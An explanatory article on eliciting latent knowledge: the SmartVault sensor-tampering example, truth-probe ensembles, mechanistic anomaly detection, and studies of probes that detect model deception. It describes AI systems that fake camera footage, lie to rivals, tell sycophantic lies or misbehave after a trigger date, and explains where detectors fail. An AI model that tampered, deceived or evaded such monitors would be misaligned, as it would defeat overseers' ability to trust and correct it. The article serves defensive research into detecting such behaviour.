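# Truth-probe disagreement and mechanistic anomaly detection as ways to flag sensor tampering

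## Sensor tampering and the narrow form of eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world when the people asking cannot check the answer. The standard example is sensor tampering. An AI system that forecasts camera footage may predict that someone will interfere with the camera, while the footage it forecasts looks normal to its overseers. A full solution would be a system that answers questions about such cases honestly. Two less ambitious strategies only flag cases that people should reject or examine, without determining what is true. One uses several truth probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state to judge whether a statement is true, and flags a case when the probes disagree. The other, mechanistic anomaly detection, flags a case when a model arrives at a familiar output in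 an unusual way.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe. Both strategies go back to that document.

### The SmartVault

The example in the 2021 document is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. A camera films the room, and a large array of actuators can stop a thief if they are combined correctly. No human knows how to do this, so an AI system runs them. The system's core is a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. Humans judge samples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The system searches many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage the second model rates highest.

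Some action sequences look good because they stop the thief. Others look good because the thief leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, or because the camera now shows a faked image. People who judge the footage cannot tell the difference, so a search that rewards good footage does not favor plans that keep the diamond safe. Extra cameras help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not rely on them because a sufficiently capable system may find plans that fool every camera at once. Overseers also cannot count on discovering the tampering later. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its announcement of a contest for solutions, ARC asked entrants to handle a case in which tampering has cut the camera and actuators off from the world and substituted a convincing simulation, so that no further action would reveal that anything was wrong.

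Once tampering stops the camera from showing the room, the predictor can forecast the footage accurately only if its computation somehow accounts for the tampering. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Overseers would need very little of this knowledge to reject the plan. A "no" to the question of whether the footage shows the real room would be enough.

### Why labels from easy cases do not settle the matter

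The obvious remedy is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Overseers can supply reliable answers only in easy cases, where a weak AI system runs the actuators and humans can follow its plans and recognize any tampering it attempts. A reporter that learns to answer correctly in these cases might also answer correctly when the plans are harder to follow.

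Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator outputs what the predictor represents as true. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the visible evidence and outputs that prediction.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera works | Yes | Yes |
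| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the image clumsily, so that a human notices | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the image perfectly | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, for which overseers have no correct labels. Adding more examples of clumsy tampering doesn't distinguish them, since both reporters get those right. If labelers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

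The human simulator is sometimes simpler than the direct translator, so training that favors simple programs may not settle on the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues give an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They suppose that the predictor tracks every cell, while humans see only total counts over large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. The direct translator needs to store the exact cell pattern behind each object, and that description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator mostly needs a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly, so it is the simpler program when the objects are large enough.

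Better labels can also fail to rule out a reporter that imitates a human. Suppose a human operator runs the vault, tries to fool other humans, and then labels the result. The camera might have a hundred software flaws, and the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer makes errors in training. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough human, who checks all hundred flaws, makes no training errors that the direct translator avoids. It still fails when the AI system finds an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows. ARC told contest entrants that it suspected better data alone would not solve the problem and that training would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behavior.

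### The problem in causal terms

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this argument formally. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects and in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions and reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides. Such variables are observable for that agent, and all others are latent.

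In the vault example, Y is whether the diamond is on the pedestal, D is the reporter's answer, E is the overseers' judgment of the right answer, and U is the training reward. Y influences the footage, which influences E. There is no direct arrow from Y to U, because the overseers cannot observe Y directly and so cannot reward an answer for matching it.

The formalism keeps two models apart, one of the environment as it is and one of the environment as the agent believes it to be. An answer y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the value the agent finds most probable given what it observes, so that for every alternative y′

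Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations),

with the probabilities taken from the agent's own model. A football referee who trusts a usually reliable linesman and repeats a mistaken call is honest without being truthful. Solving ELK then means finding a training strategy whose output is an honest agent that is also "robustly capable", meaning that it acts optimally however the conditions in its environment shift.

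The proof compares two goals that an agent might acquire in training:

- a reward of 1 when D is the most probable value of Y given the agent's observations, and 0 otherwise
- a reward of 1 when D equals E, and 0 otherwise

As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers maximize both objectives, so the training data can't distinguish between them. The objectives favor different answers in any situation outside training where the evaluator errs. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore produce an evaluation simulator, Friedl and colleagues' more general term for the human simulator, even when all the feedback was correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

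Here, "indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm could output either agent. The theorem therefore shows that they have no guarantee of avoiding the bad outcome, but not how likely that outcome is. It also does not cover methods that look inside the model and favor one agent on that basis, so the approach ARC had informally recommended remains possible.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that developers and agent describe the world with the same variables. *ARC's first technical report* had identified the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. The formal result shows that the ambiguity would remain even if a perfect shared vocabulary removed that difficulty.

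### What narrow elicitation asks for

Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to what they call narrow elicitation, which requires right answers only to questions that humans already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what is going on. One such question is whether someone tampered with a camera. The restriction excludes questions without a clear answer, such as whether an object that a machine assembled atom by atom counts as a real strawberry. Narrow elicitation also does not require the AI system to explain any important events that no human could grasp or ask about.

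The restricted problem requires that overseers can distinguish the causal history they expect behind a good-looking observation from any other history that could produce it. A person who sees healthy people on a screen assumes that the people are fine, that a working camera filmed them, and that the recording arrived unaltered. But the data may not come from the camera, the camera may be pointing at a film, or the people may be actors. In each of these cases, the scene looks normal only because someone did extra work to make it look that way. Overseers do not need a description of what happened instead. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance" as an answer, provided the system does not report the unusual history as the usual one.

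Two of their examples show when an ordinary human explanation is acceptable and when it is wrong. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7". Even if tiny machines in his brain nudged him toward 7, "randomness" is still an acceptable explanation, because humans had no better account of the choice to begin with. In the second, Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris". Humans would explain this by saying that Bob learned the fact and is recalling it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the word, the answer "he learned it in school" is plainly wrong.

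The authors think this modest goal may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people unharmed and free to grow wiser, people can postpone the hard questions about what they want. The authors acknowledge that this goal doesn't cover manipulation too subtle for its victim to recognize. An advertisement that changes someone's values over five years might not conflict with that person's understanding of cause and effect, so narrow elicitation would miss it. They hope to deal with such cases by other means.

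### What a flag can and cannot deliver

Narrow elicitation mainly requires the answer to a yes-or-no question, which a flag can provide. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), ARC framed the question as whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason or for a different one. A detector that raised a flag whenever, and only when, the reason was different would let overseers reject every tampering plan without learning how any of them worked. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a study of such detectors in language models, describes using a flag either to filter out the suspect episode or to start a closer investigation.

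A flag does not show whether the diamond is gone, since a thief can fake the image and then fail to get past the door. It also does not distinguish harmful anomalies from harmless ones or help choose among several flagged plans. The last limitation matters because people want the SmartVault for plans they could not have thought of. A detector that reacted to anything new would reject those plans along with the tampering, leaving its overseers with the simple plans they could already check by hand.

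The 2021 document contains early versions of both strategies. One of its suggestions for someone who had to cope with a powerful AI system at short notice is to train many varied reporters and treat an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. The direction ARC was "currently most excited about" was examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another, which later developed into mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC has continued with this second approach. Its executive director wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the organization's agenda is to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks and use them to detect misalignment.

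### Probes, data sets and error measures

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. A truth probe uses the activations for a statement to score how likely the statement is to be true. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers set the weights using statements they already know to be true or false. A candidate truth probe is any probe or reporter that fits all the cases researchers can check. It may track the truth, or it may track something else that agreed with the truth in those cases, as the human simulator does.

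Both strategies start from a trusted set, cases simple enough for overseers to be sure that no tampering occurred. This requirement is stricter than the one for the easy cases used to train a reporter, which could include clumsy tampering as long as it was labeled correctly. The untrusted set holds the harder cases, in which tampering may have occurred and nobody has true labels. Researchers test a detector on artificial examples whose true labels they know, and they use those labels only for scoring.

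A detector can miss a tampered case or raise a false alarm on a sound one. Most detectors produce a suspicion score, so overseers can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold for raising a flag. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen tampered case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose two tampered cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The tampered case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

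A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. If one plan in a thousand involves tampering, and a detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest, it raises about 55 false alarms for each real catch. Misses are also a problem in the SmartVault, where the system searches for plans that look good. If it discards flagged plans and keeps searching, it can still choose a tampering plan that the detector missed.

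How well probes read a model's beliefs today depends heavily on the test. The research organization FAR.AI reports in *SynthDeception* (2026) that probes can beat leading monitors that see only a model's actions at detecting deception and sabotage in simulated tasks. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that, across 31 open-weight models, activation probes were better at catching lies told on instruction in more capable models. But the probes did much worse on 13 models with hidden beliefs that the researchers had trained in and verified. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

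A truth probe can also look accurate on ordinary statements and still follow the point of view of a role the model adopts. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed between 41 and 89 percent of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, against 3 to 6 percent without the role, and the readings of linear truth probes shifted toward "true" along with the answers. Removing the truth directions from the models' activations reduced the effect by at most 13 percent, so the answers did not mainly depend on those directions.

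## Flagging when candidate truth probes disagree

A probe's fit to the trusted set doesn't indicate how it will behave on a tampered case. But if several probes that fit the trusted set disagree about a case, at least one must be wrong. Overseers can act on that disagreement without labels for the untrusted cases and without deciding which probe is right.

### Two rules for turning scores into a flag

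Researchers train several candidate probes and keep those that answer held-out trusted cases correctly. They run these probes on each new input and flag the input if the answers conflict. No trusted case involves tampering, so the training answer to "Did someone tamper with the camera?" would always be "no". "Is the diamond missing?" is a better question to train on because both answers can occur in trusted cases.

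Let r₁, …, rₖ be the probabilities that k candidates assign to "missing". When the footage shows the diamond in place, a high score amounts to a report of tampering. Two simple rules use these scores with a threshold t:

- Spread: flag if max(r₁, …, rₖ) − min(r₁, …, rₖ) > t.
- Worst case: flag if max(r₁, …, rₖ) > t.

The spread can never exceed the maximum, so at the same threshold the worst-case rule flags everything that the spread rule flags. The two quantities are equal when some candidate gives a score of zero. If the ensemble contains a human simulator, which scores close to zero on convincing footage, the rules nearly coincide there. Here is how three candidates might behave with a threshold of 0.5:

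| Case | Scores | Spread | Maximum | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | Neither rule |
| Perfect fake, one candidate detects it | 0.02, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | Both rules |
| Perfect fake, all candidates detect it | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.97 | Worst case only |

The last row shows an odd weakness of the spread rule, which is that it flags nothing if every candidate tracks the truth. Overseers can avoid this by keeping a model of human judgment in the ensemble. One advantage of the spread rule is that nobody has to specify which answer is alarming, so it works for any yes-or-no question about the scene.

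### Why a lone alarm counts

The worst-case rule comes from a short passage headed "Ensembling" in the 2021 document. The argument depends on which way bad candidates err. Christiano and colleagues expect that a reporter that does well in training but fails later most likely resembles a human simulator. Such a reporter misses tampering that people would miss, but it has no similar tendency to raise alarms that people would not raise. If nine candidates report no tampering and one reports tampering, the nine may share one flaw, and a majority vote would discard the only useful answer.

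Under this rule, a falsely reassuring candidate does no harm because it never raises the maximum. Researchers can therefore try different training methods without worrying that one accidentally favors the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues add that without an ensemble they would probably recommend a much more conservative approach overall.

Flagging cases where the candidates disagree increases false alarms. If each of 20 candidates wrongly reports tampering in 1 percent of untampered cases, and their errors are independent, the ensemble flags about 18 percent of those cases.

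A stated limit of the argument is that it fails if training rewards any candidate for frightening answers, or if candidates are "diverse for diversity's sake". An alarm then reflects the training objective and provides little information about the vault.

Researchers who search for a linear probe that fits the trusted data but disagrees on a new input will find one for almost any input, whether or not it involves tampering. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, and a probe with weights w fits all 1,000 trusted cases. Since there are more activations than cases, some directions are at right angles to the activations of every trusted case. For almost any new input x, one of these directions, u, satisfies u·x ≠ 0. The probe w + cu then gives the same scores as w on every trusted case, but its score on x differs by c(u·x), which can be made any size by choosing c.

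More elaborate reporters can also disagree without revealing anything the predictor knows. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) discusses proposals to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the grounds that a human simulator answers identically for a real diamond and a perfect fake. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds a person would consider consistent with the footage, then answers as if that world were real. Several candidates under pressure to differ could each pick a different world, and their disagreements would show only where people are uncertain.

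### Where candidates come from

Researchers can also produce different candidates without rewarding them for differing. Christiano and colleagues suggest collecting labels from different people, who will make different mistakes, and adding a small amount of extremely carefully labeled data. Some candidates would train on cases chosen to be hard for a bad reporter. Others would train on data withheld from the predictor, so that the predictor has less information about what the evaluators can detect. Researchers can vary the architecture and optimization algorithm as well.

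Regularization, which adds penalties in training to favor some solutions over others, is another source of variety. A penalty on computation favors a reporter that reads off what the predictor has already computed over one that repeats a person's reasoning from the footage. Another penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors. A human simulator would work with any accurate predictor because it needs only the footage, whereas a direct translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world. Christiano and colleagues know of ways around these penalties, so they recommend training candidates with many combinations of them. For example, a human simulator can get around the second penalty by testing whether it is attached to the expected predictor and answering inconsistently if it is not.

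Experiments suggest that varying a probe's prompt is more useful than varying only its random seed. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied deception probes trained on pairs of contrasting instructions. The choice of prompt accounted for 70.6 percent of the variance in performance. A single universal probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), the variance between seeds grew as test data moved further from the training data, but the overall pattern of decline was the same for all seeds.

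It is also possible to look for candidates without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search. The method turns each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". It then looks for a probe p that minimizes the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

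The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second rules out the empty solution of assigning 0.5 to everything. The search uses no human judgments, so it isn't built to favor what a person would say. It also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so researchers need a few trusted cases to identify it.

Collin Burns, the first author, argued in December 2022 that such a search might find all the candidates worth considering. A language model computes features that help it predict text. These may include whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it, but what Bill Gates in particular would think of it is rarely useful enough to compute. Burns therefore expected a model to represent only a small number of truth-like features consistently. Researchers could find one, then look for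 another that also satisfies the consistency conditions but is uncorrelated with the first, and repeat until they find no more. He imagined that one to three bits of information would then be enough to identify the model's own belief, and thought that even ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

If Burns is right, arbitrary probes that disagree stop being a problem, because every candidate corresponds to something the model really computes. But he acknowledged that a model might encode a fact without representing whether a sentence about it is true.

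Burns's way of picking out the right candidate also needs care in the SmartVault. He proposed using questions too hard for humans, on which a "what a human would say" feature should stay near 50 percent while the model's own belief is confident. But a perfect fake would make humans confidently wrong, so the feature would not stay near 50 percent. Overseers would have to identify the features on other questions and hope that they keep their meaning when someone tampers with the camera. Flagging on disagreement avoids this step because it uses all the candidates without deciding which is which.

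### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train for diversity directly, and for their purpose it works well. In their running example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could learn to recognize either the animals or the backgrounds, and no labeled photograph distinguishes the two. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output heads. It uses the labeled data together with unlabeled data from the new setting, where cows may stand on sand, and minimizes

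Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

L is a head's error on the labeled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled data, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. R stops a head from giving the same answer to everything. Lee and colleagues aim for independence because a head that reversed another's answers would always disagree with it while relying on the same feature. They then obtain labels for a few of the inputs the heads disagree on most and keep the head that gets those right.

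One test of DivDis uses pictures of land birds and water birds, with training data in which the background always matches the bird. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4 percent accuracy. An ordinary ensemble of two classifiers reached 34.8 percent, and using the DivDis labeling step to choose between them raised this only to 36.0 percent, evidently because both had learned similar rules. Likewise, if the human simulator is the easy solution, ordinary variation in training may produce a large ensemble that consists entirely of human simulators, with no direct translator.

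Overseers can't adopt DivDis unchanged, because nobody can supply the correct label for a perfect fake. If they skip the second stage and treat disagreement as a flag, the training objective itself produces false alarms. Two independent heads that each answer "missing" for a fraction q of the untrusted cases disagree on 2q(1 − q) of them. With q = 0.1, that is 18 percent of cases, even if none involves tampering. In practice, training balances independence against the other terms in the objective, so the rate may be lower, but the independence term always pushes toward more disagreement.

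Lee and colleagues describe one way to choose between heads without new labels. They trained two heads on images that paired a handwritten digit with a picture of a vehicle, where the digit always matched the vehicle type. They could see from a visualization of a single training image that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Overseers could choose between candidate probes in a similar way if they could tell what information in the predictor's state each one uses. Diversity training would then only propose candidates, and overseers would count an alarm only if the probe that raised it had passed this inspection.

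### At least one candidate must track the truth

The flag is reliable on a tampered input only if at least one candidate tracks the truth on that input. This can be a different candidate for each input, so no single candidate has to be a direct translator everywhere. The spread rule also needs another candidate to give a different answer. Christiano and colleagues concede that ensuring at least one reporter detects each problem "isn't necessarily that much easier" than the original task.

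Two of the contest's counterexamples concern this condition. Some entrants proposed training many reporters with different data or random seeds, then selecting those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center replied that this helps only if the ensemble contains direct translators. Even then, if training tends to produce human simulators, they will outnumber the translators and selecting for agreement will favor them.

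This objection applies to selection, which uses agreement to decide which reporters to keep. With nine human simulators and one direct translator, selection would discard the translator, while flagging on disagreement keeps it and flags cases where its answer differs from the others. Both approaches fail if the ensemble contains no translator. The Alignment Research Center considered getting a translator into the ensemble the harder part of the problem and wrote that getting even one "would already capture most of the value".

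Other entrants hoped to get a direct translator by chance, by giving each reporter a random subset of the predictor's activations. They expected some subsets to contain enough information for direct translation but too little for human simulation. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, human simulation needs far fewer activations than direct translation, so almost every subset large enough for translation also permits simulation.

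For a rough estimate, suppose translation needs 1,000 particular activations, simulation needs 10 others, and each activation survives with probability q. A useful subset keeps all of the 1,000 and loses at least one of the 10, which happens with probability q¹⁰⁰⁰(1 − q¹⁰). This probability is highest when q is about 0.999, but even then only about one subset in 270 is useful, so an ensemble of a thousand subsets would contain around four useful ones. If the predictor stores a second copy of each of the 10 activations, the probability at the same q falls below four in a million. Large random ensembles could therefore satisfy the condition in some models and almost never satisfy it in others.

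### Do probes diverge outside their training data?

Recent experiments show that probes can agree perfectly on familiar cases but rank unfamiliar ones in nearly opposite orders. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, for example, Jayabahu (2026) had language models play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be tracking either. On rival trials they are always opposite, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer sum to 1.

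Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions about deceiving rivals. He fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction and a new probe for each of the other instructions. Under one of those instructions, the reference probe and the new probe both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, the reference probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the new probe had 0.080, so the new probe ranked the trials almost backward. A change of prompt was enough to produce two probes of which only one tracked the truth, without anyone training them to differ. However, AUROC measures ranking, so the result does not show how often a flag with a fixed threshold would have caught the conflict.

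The choice of layer can have the same effect. A Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals answered falsely on every rival trial. Probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the model's final layer, but reached 1.000 at earlier layers. Candidates from several layers would thus have included one that tracked the truth, even though none had been trained on labeled examples of deception.

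That success may depend on the prompt stating the bit, since early layers could hold a copy of it. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Jayabahu found that probes fitted on ally trials alone then scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at all the layers he sampled in one Gemma run. Probes fitted on labeled examples from both roles recovered the bit perfectly in deeper layers of the same kind of model. The information was present, but fitting probes on the trusted cases did not recover it. The model in the first run also answered only 73 percent of ally questions correctly, so its trusted cases were less clean than in the simple game.

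In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probe performance in Llama-3.3-70B similarly depended on the training data. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, transferred well to the other four. But they did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to match the user's. An ensemble of probes trained only on those five kinds would have had no good candidate for detecting sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types of data together did well on each, but its training data included examples of the lies it had to detect.

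The same study offers a way to check whether candidates really differ. Researchers often compare two linear probes by the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes trained on different samples of the same data had an average similarity of only 0.25, which looks like substantial diversity. But activations vary along relatively few directions, and weights along the others barely affect a probe's answers. Ying and colleagues instead use

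aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This equals the correlation between the two probes' raw scores on the test data. It explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. Calculating it requires no labels, so overseers could apply it to the untrusted set and discard near-duplicates.

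Restricting what a probe can read may also yield better candidates. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other data sets, where it scored AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. They then limited the probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With 8 to 15 well-chosen components, it did nearly as well as probes trained on the test data. Finding those components required labels from the test data, and overseers lack such labels for hidden tampering. When a language model instead chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without using those labels, the middle score rose from 0.706 to 0.881, but the lowest rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. Choosing components deliberately can therefore achieve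 some of what the contest entrants hoped to get from random subsets.

Probes also disagree when there is no deception, which may be the most serious practical difficulty for the flag. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize correct answers in seven sets of ordinary questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Probes from similar tasks transferred to one another, but most others did not, and combining the probes from six tasks could not reproduce a good probe for the seventh. By contrast, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on a broad question-answering test than probes trained on that test's own questions. Still, an ensemble like that of Azizian and colleagues could flag an honest answer merely because its topic was new. Overseers could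 estimate how often this happens by leaving whole types of trusted cases out of training and measuring how often the candidate probes disagree on them.

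## Flagging when the usual explanation does not apply

Flagging by disagreement requires at least one candidate probe that tracks the truth. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags cases without truth probes. Researchers look for an explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts a safe-looking diamond on the trusted set. They then flag a new case if the predictor makes the same forecast but the explanation does not account for it.

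### From consistent answers to explained forecasts

The idea goes back to a passage in the 2021 document headed "examine 'reasons' for consistency". People expect a reporter's answers to be consistent in familiar ways, so that if the diamond is in the room after 10 minutes, it is probably still there after 11. Christiano and colleagues thought that a direct translator and a human simulator could both meet such expectations, but for different reasons. The direct translator reads its answers from the predictor, which contains some structure that keeps diamonds in place, while the human simulator searches for a consistent story behind the footage.

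A reason here is a way to verify that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole computation on many inputs and check the results. The check can be much quicker if one neuron represents "diamond in the room at 10 minutes", another represents "diamond in the room at 11 minutes", and a large weight connects them. Christiano and colleagues hoped that training could favor reporters whose consistency depends on facts about the predictor, but they said they did not yet have a good answer to what reasons are or how to use them.

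In November 2022, Paul Christiano simplified the plan by leaving out the reporter and asking why the predictor's own forecasts look the way they do. By then, the Alignment Research Center was working almost entirely on this approach. Forecasts that show the diamond have a very specific pattern: millions of pixels form the image, cameras at different angles agree, and the picture stays the same over time. Something in the predictor must produce this pattern.

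One explanation for the forecast is that training pushed the predictor to match real footage, in which diamonds stay put. Christiano wanted an explanation that refers only to the predictor's weights and its typical inputs, since these determine the forecast however the weights came about. That explanation would differ between predictors. One might represent objects as basic units and use a rule that they persist. Another might simulate physics, so that the diamond looks stable because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

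Suppose the second explanation is right, and a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation would not apply even if the copy were accurate to the last atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement. Christiano suspected that no robber could steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera "for the normal reason". If it did still appear for the normal reason after some action, he thought, people could plausibly define that action as not stealing the diamond.

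### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

The general problem has four ingredients:

- f is the behavior to explain, expressed as a number. It could be 1 if the forecast shows a safe diamond and 0 if it does not.
- D is the trusted set.
- π is an explanation of how f behaves on D.
- x* is a new input.

A detector flags x* if the mechanisms in π that explain the variation on D account for too little of the difference f(x*) − E[f], where E[f] is the average of f over D.

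The choice of f determines what counts as an anomaly. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 document, suggested applying the method to the predictor together with the check for a diamond in its forecast, but not to the system that chooses the plan. An unfamiliar way of choosing a plan would then not be an anomaly in itself, although an unfamiliar plan could still change why the diamond appears in the forecast.

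Xu contrasted mechanistic anomaly detection with ordinary anomaly detection in a factory, where inspectors measure each widget and reject any that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The inspectors only need to know that the average widget is good, not what a bad one looks like. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same reasoning to how a model computes its output.

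An input can be unusual without being an anomaly. A model that has learned to add may use the same algorithm on numbers larger than any it was trained on, in which case a good detector would not flag the input. An ordinary input can also be an anomaly, if the model processes it in a way that it never processed the trusted cases.

A test problem proposed by the Alignment Research Center shows how the same observations can have different causes. In the Game of Life, small patterns called gliders travel diagonally across the grid. Suppose a grid has two sensors, and in every trusted case the second fires exactly 200 steps after the first because one glider passes over both. On a new input, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The readings are identical to those in the trusted cases, so only a detector that tracks the computation behind them can distinguish the new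 case.

An explanation also has to include conditions that never vary on the trusted set. Xu and Filan discussed a model that checks whether it has reached day 50 and misbehaves if it has, while the trusted cases end on day 40. Any explanation of the model's good behavior has to mention that the check always finds that day 50 has not arrived. A different result on day 50 is then an anomaly, even if nobody knows what the model will do next. But the same method could raise a false alarm the first time a harmless model encounters a new calendar year.

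### The attribution rule

Real behavior rarely has a single cause. A predictor might use a thousand rules of thumb to conclude that an image will not change. The explanation for its prediction may also include tampering, because tampering could have some probability under the conditions that produced D even if no case in D contains it. Overseers do not know which of these reasons are bad, but if they prepare D carefully, they can be confident that the bad ones together account for only a small part of the behavior.

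Christiano's rule relies on this. Suppose the behavior has N separate reasons, which occur on D with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. Overseers choose a small number ε and call a set S of reasons "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behavior:

Σ_{k∈S} p_k ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

For a new input x*, the rule calculates the share of the behavior that each plausibly good set of reasons explains and takes the smallest. If this share is low, a set that could be the complete set of good reasons fails to explain what happened on x*. The rule then assumes that this set is the complete one and flags the input.

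For example, suppose four reasons explain all of the behavior on D, and ε = 0.01:

| Reason | Probability on D | What the other three explain | Can a plausibly good set omit it? | Smallest share explained if this reason alone drives x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | No | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | No | 1 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.905 | No | 1 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.995 | Yes | 0, so the rule flags x* |

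If reason 2 accounts for 70 percent of the behavior on x* and reason 4 accounts for the rest, the smallest share is 0.7, and whether x* is flagged depends on the threshold overseers set.

The rule works badly when many rare reasons produce the behavior. Suppose there are 1,000 reasons with a probability of 0.001 each, and ε is still 0.01. A plausibly good set can omit any ten of them. If a single reason drives the behavior on an input, some plausibly good set omits that reason, so the rule flags the input even if it is just like those in D. An input that draws equally on all 1,000 reasons would pass, since omitting ten of them leaves 99 percent of the behavior explained.

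The Alignment Research Center considered such false alarms mild and manageable. It gave an example with a billion equally important reasons and an ε of one in a billion, and suggested two remedies. Overseers could make ε smaller or ask the AI system for a range of plans that rely on the reasons in their usual proportions. In the example with 1,000 reasons, any plausibly good set of reasons would explain at least 99 percent of the behavior across such a range, even though it might explain none of the behavior for a particular plan.

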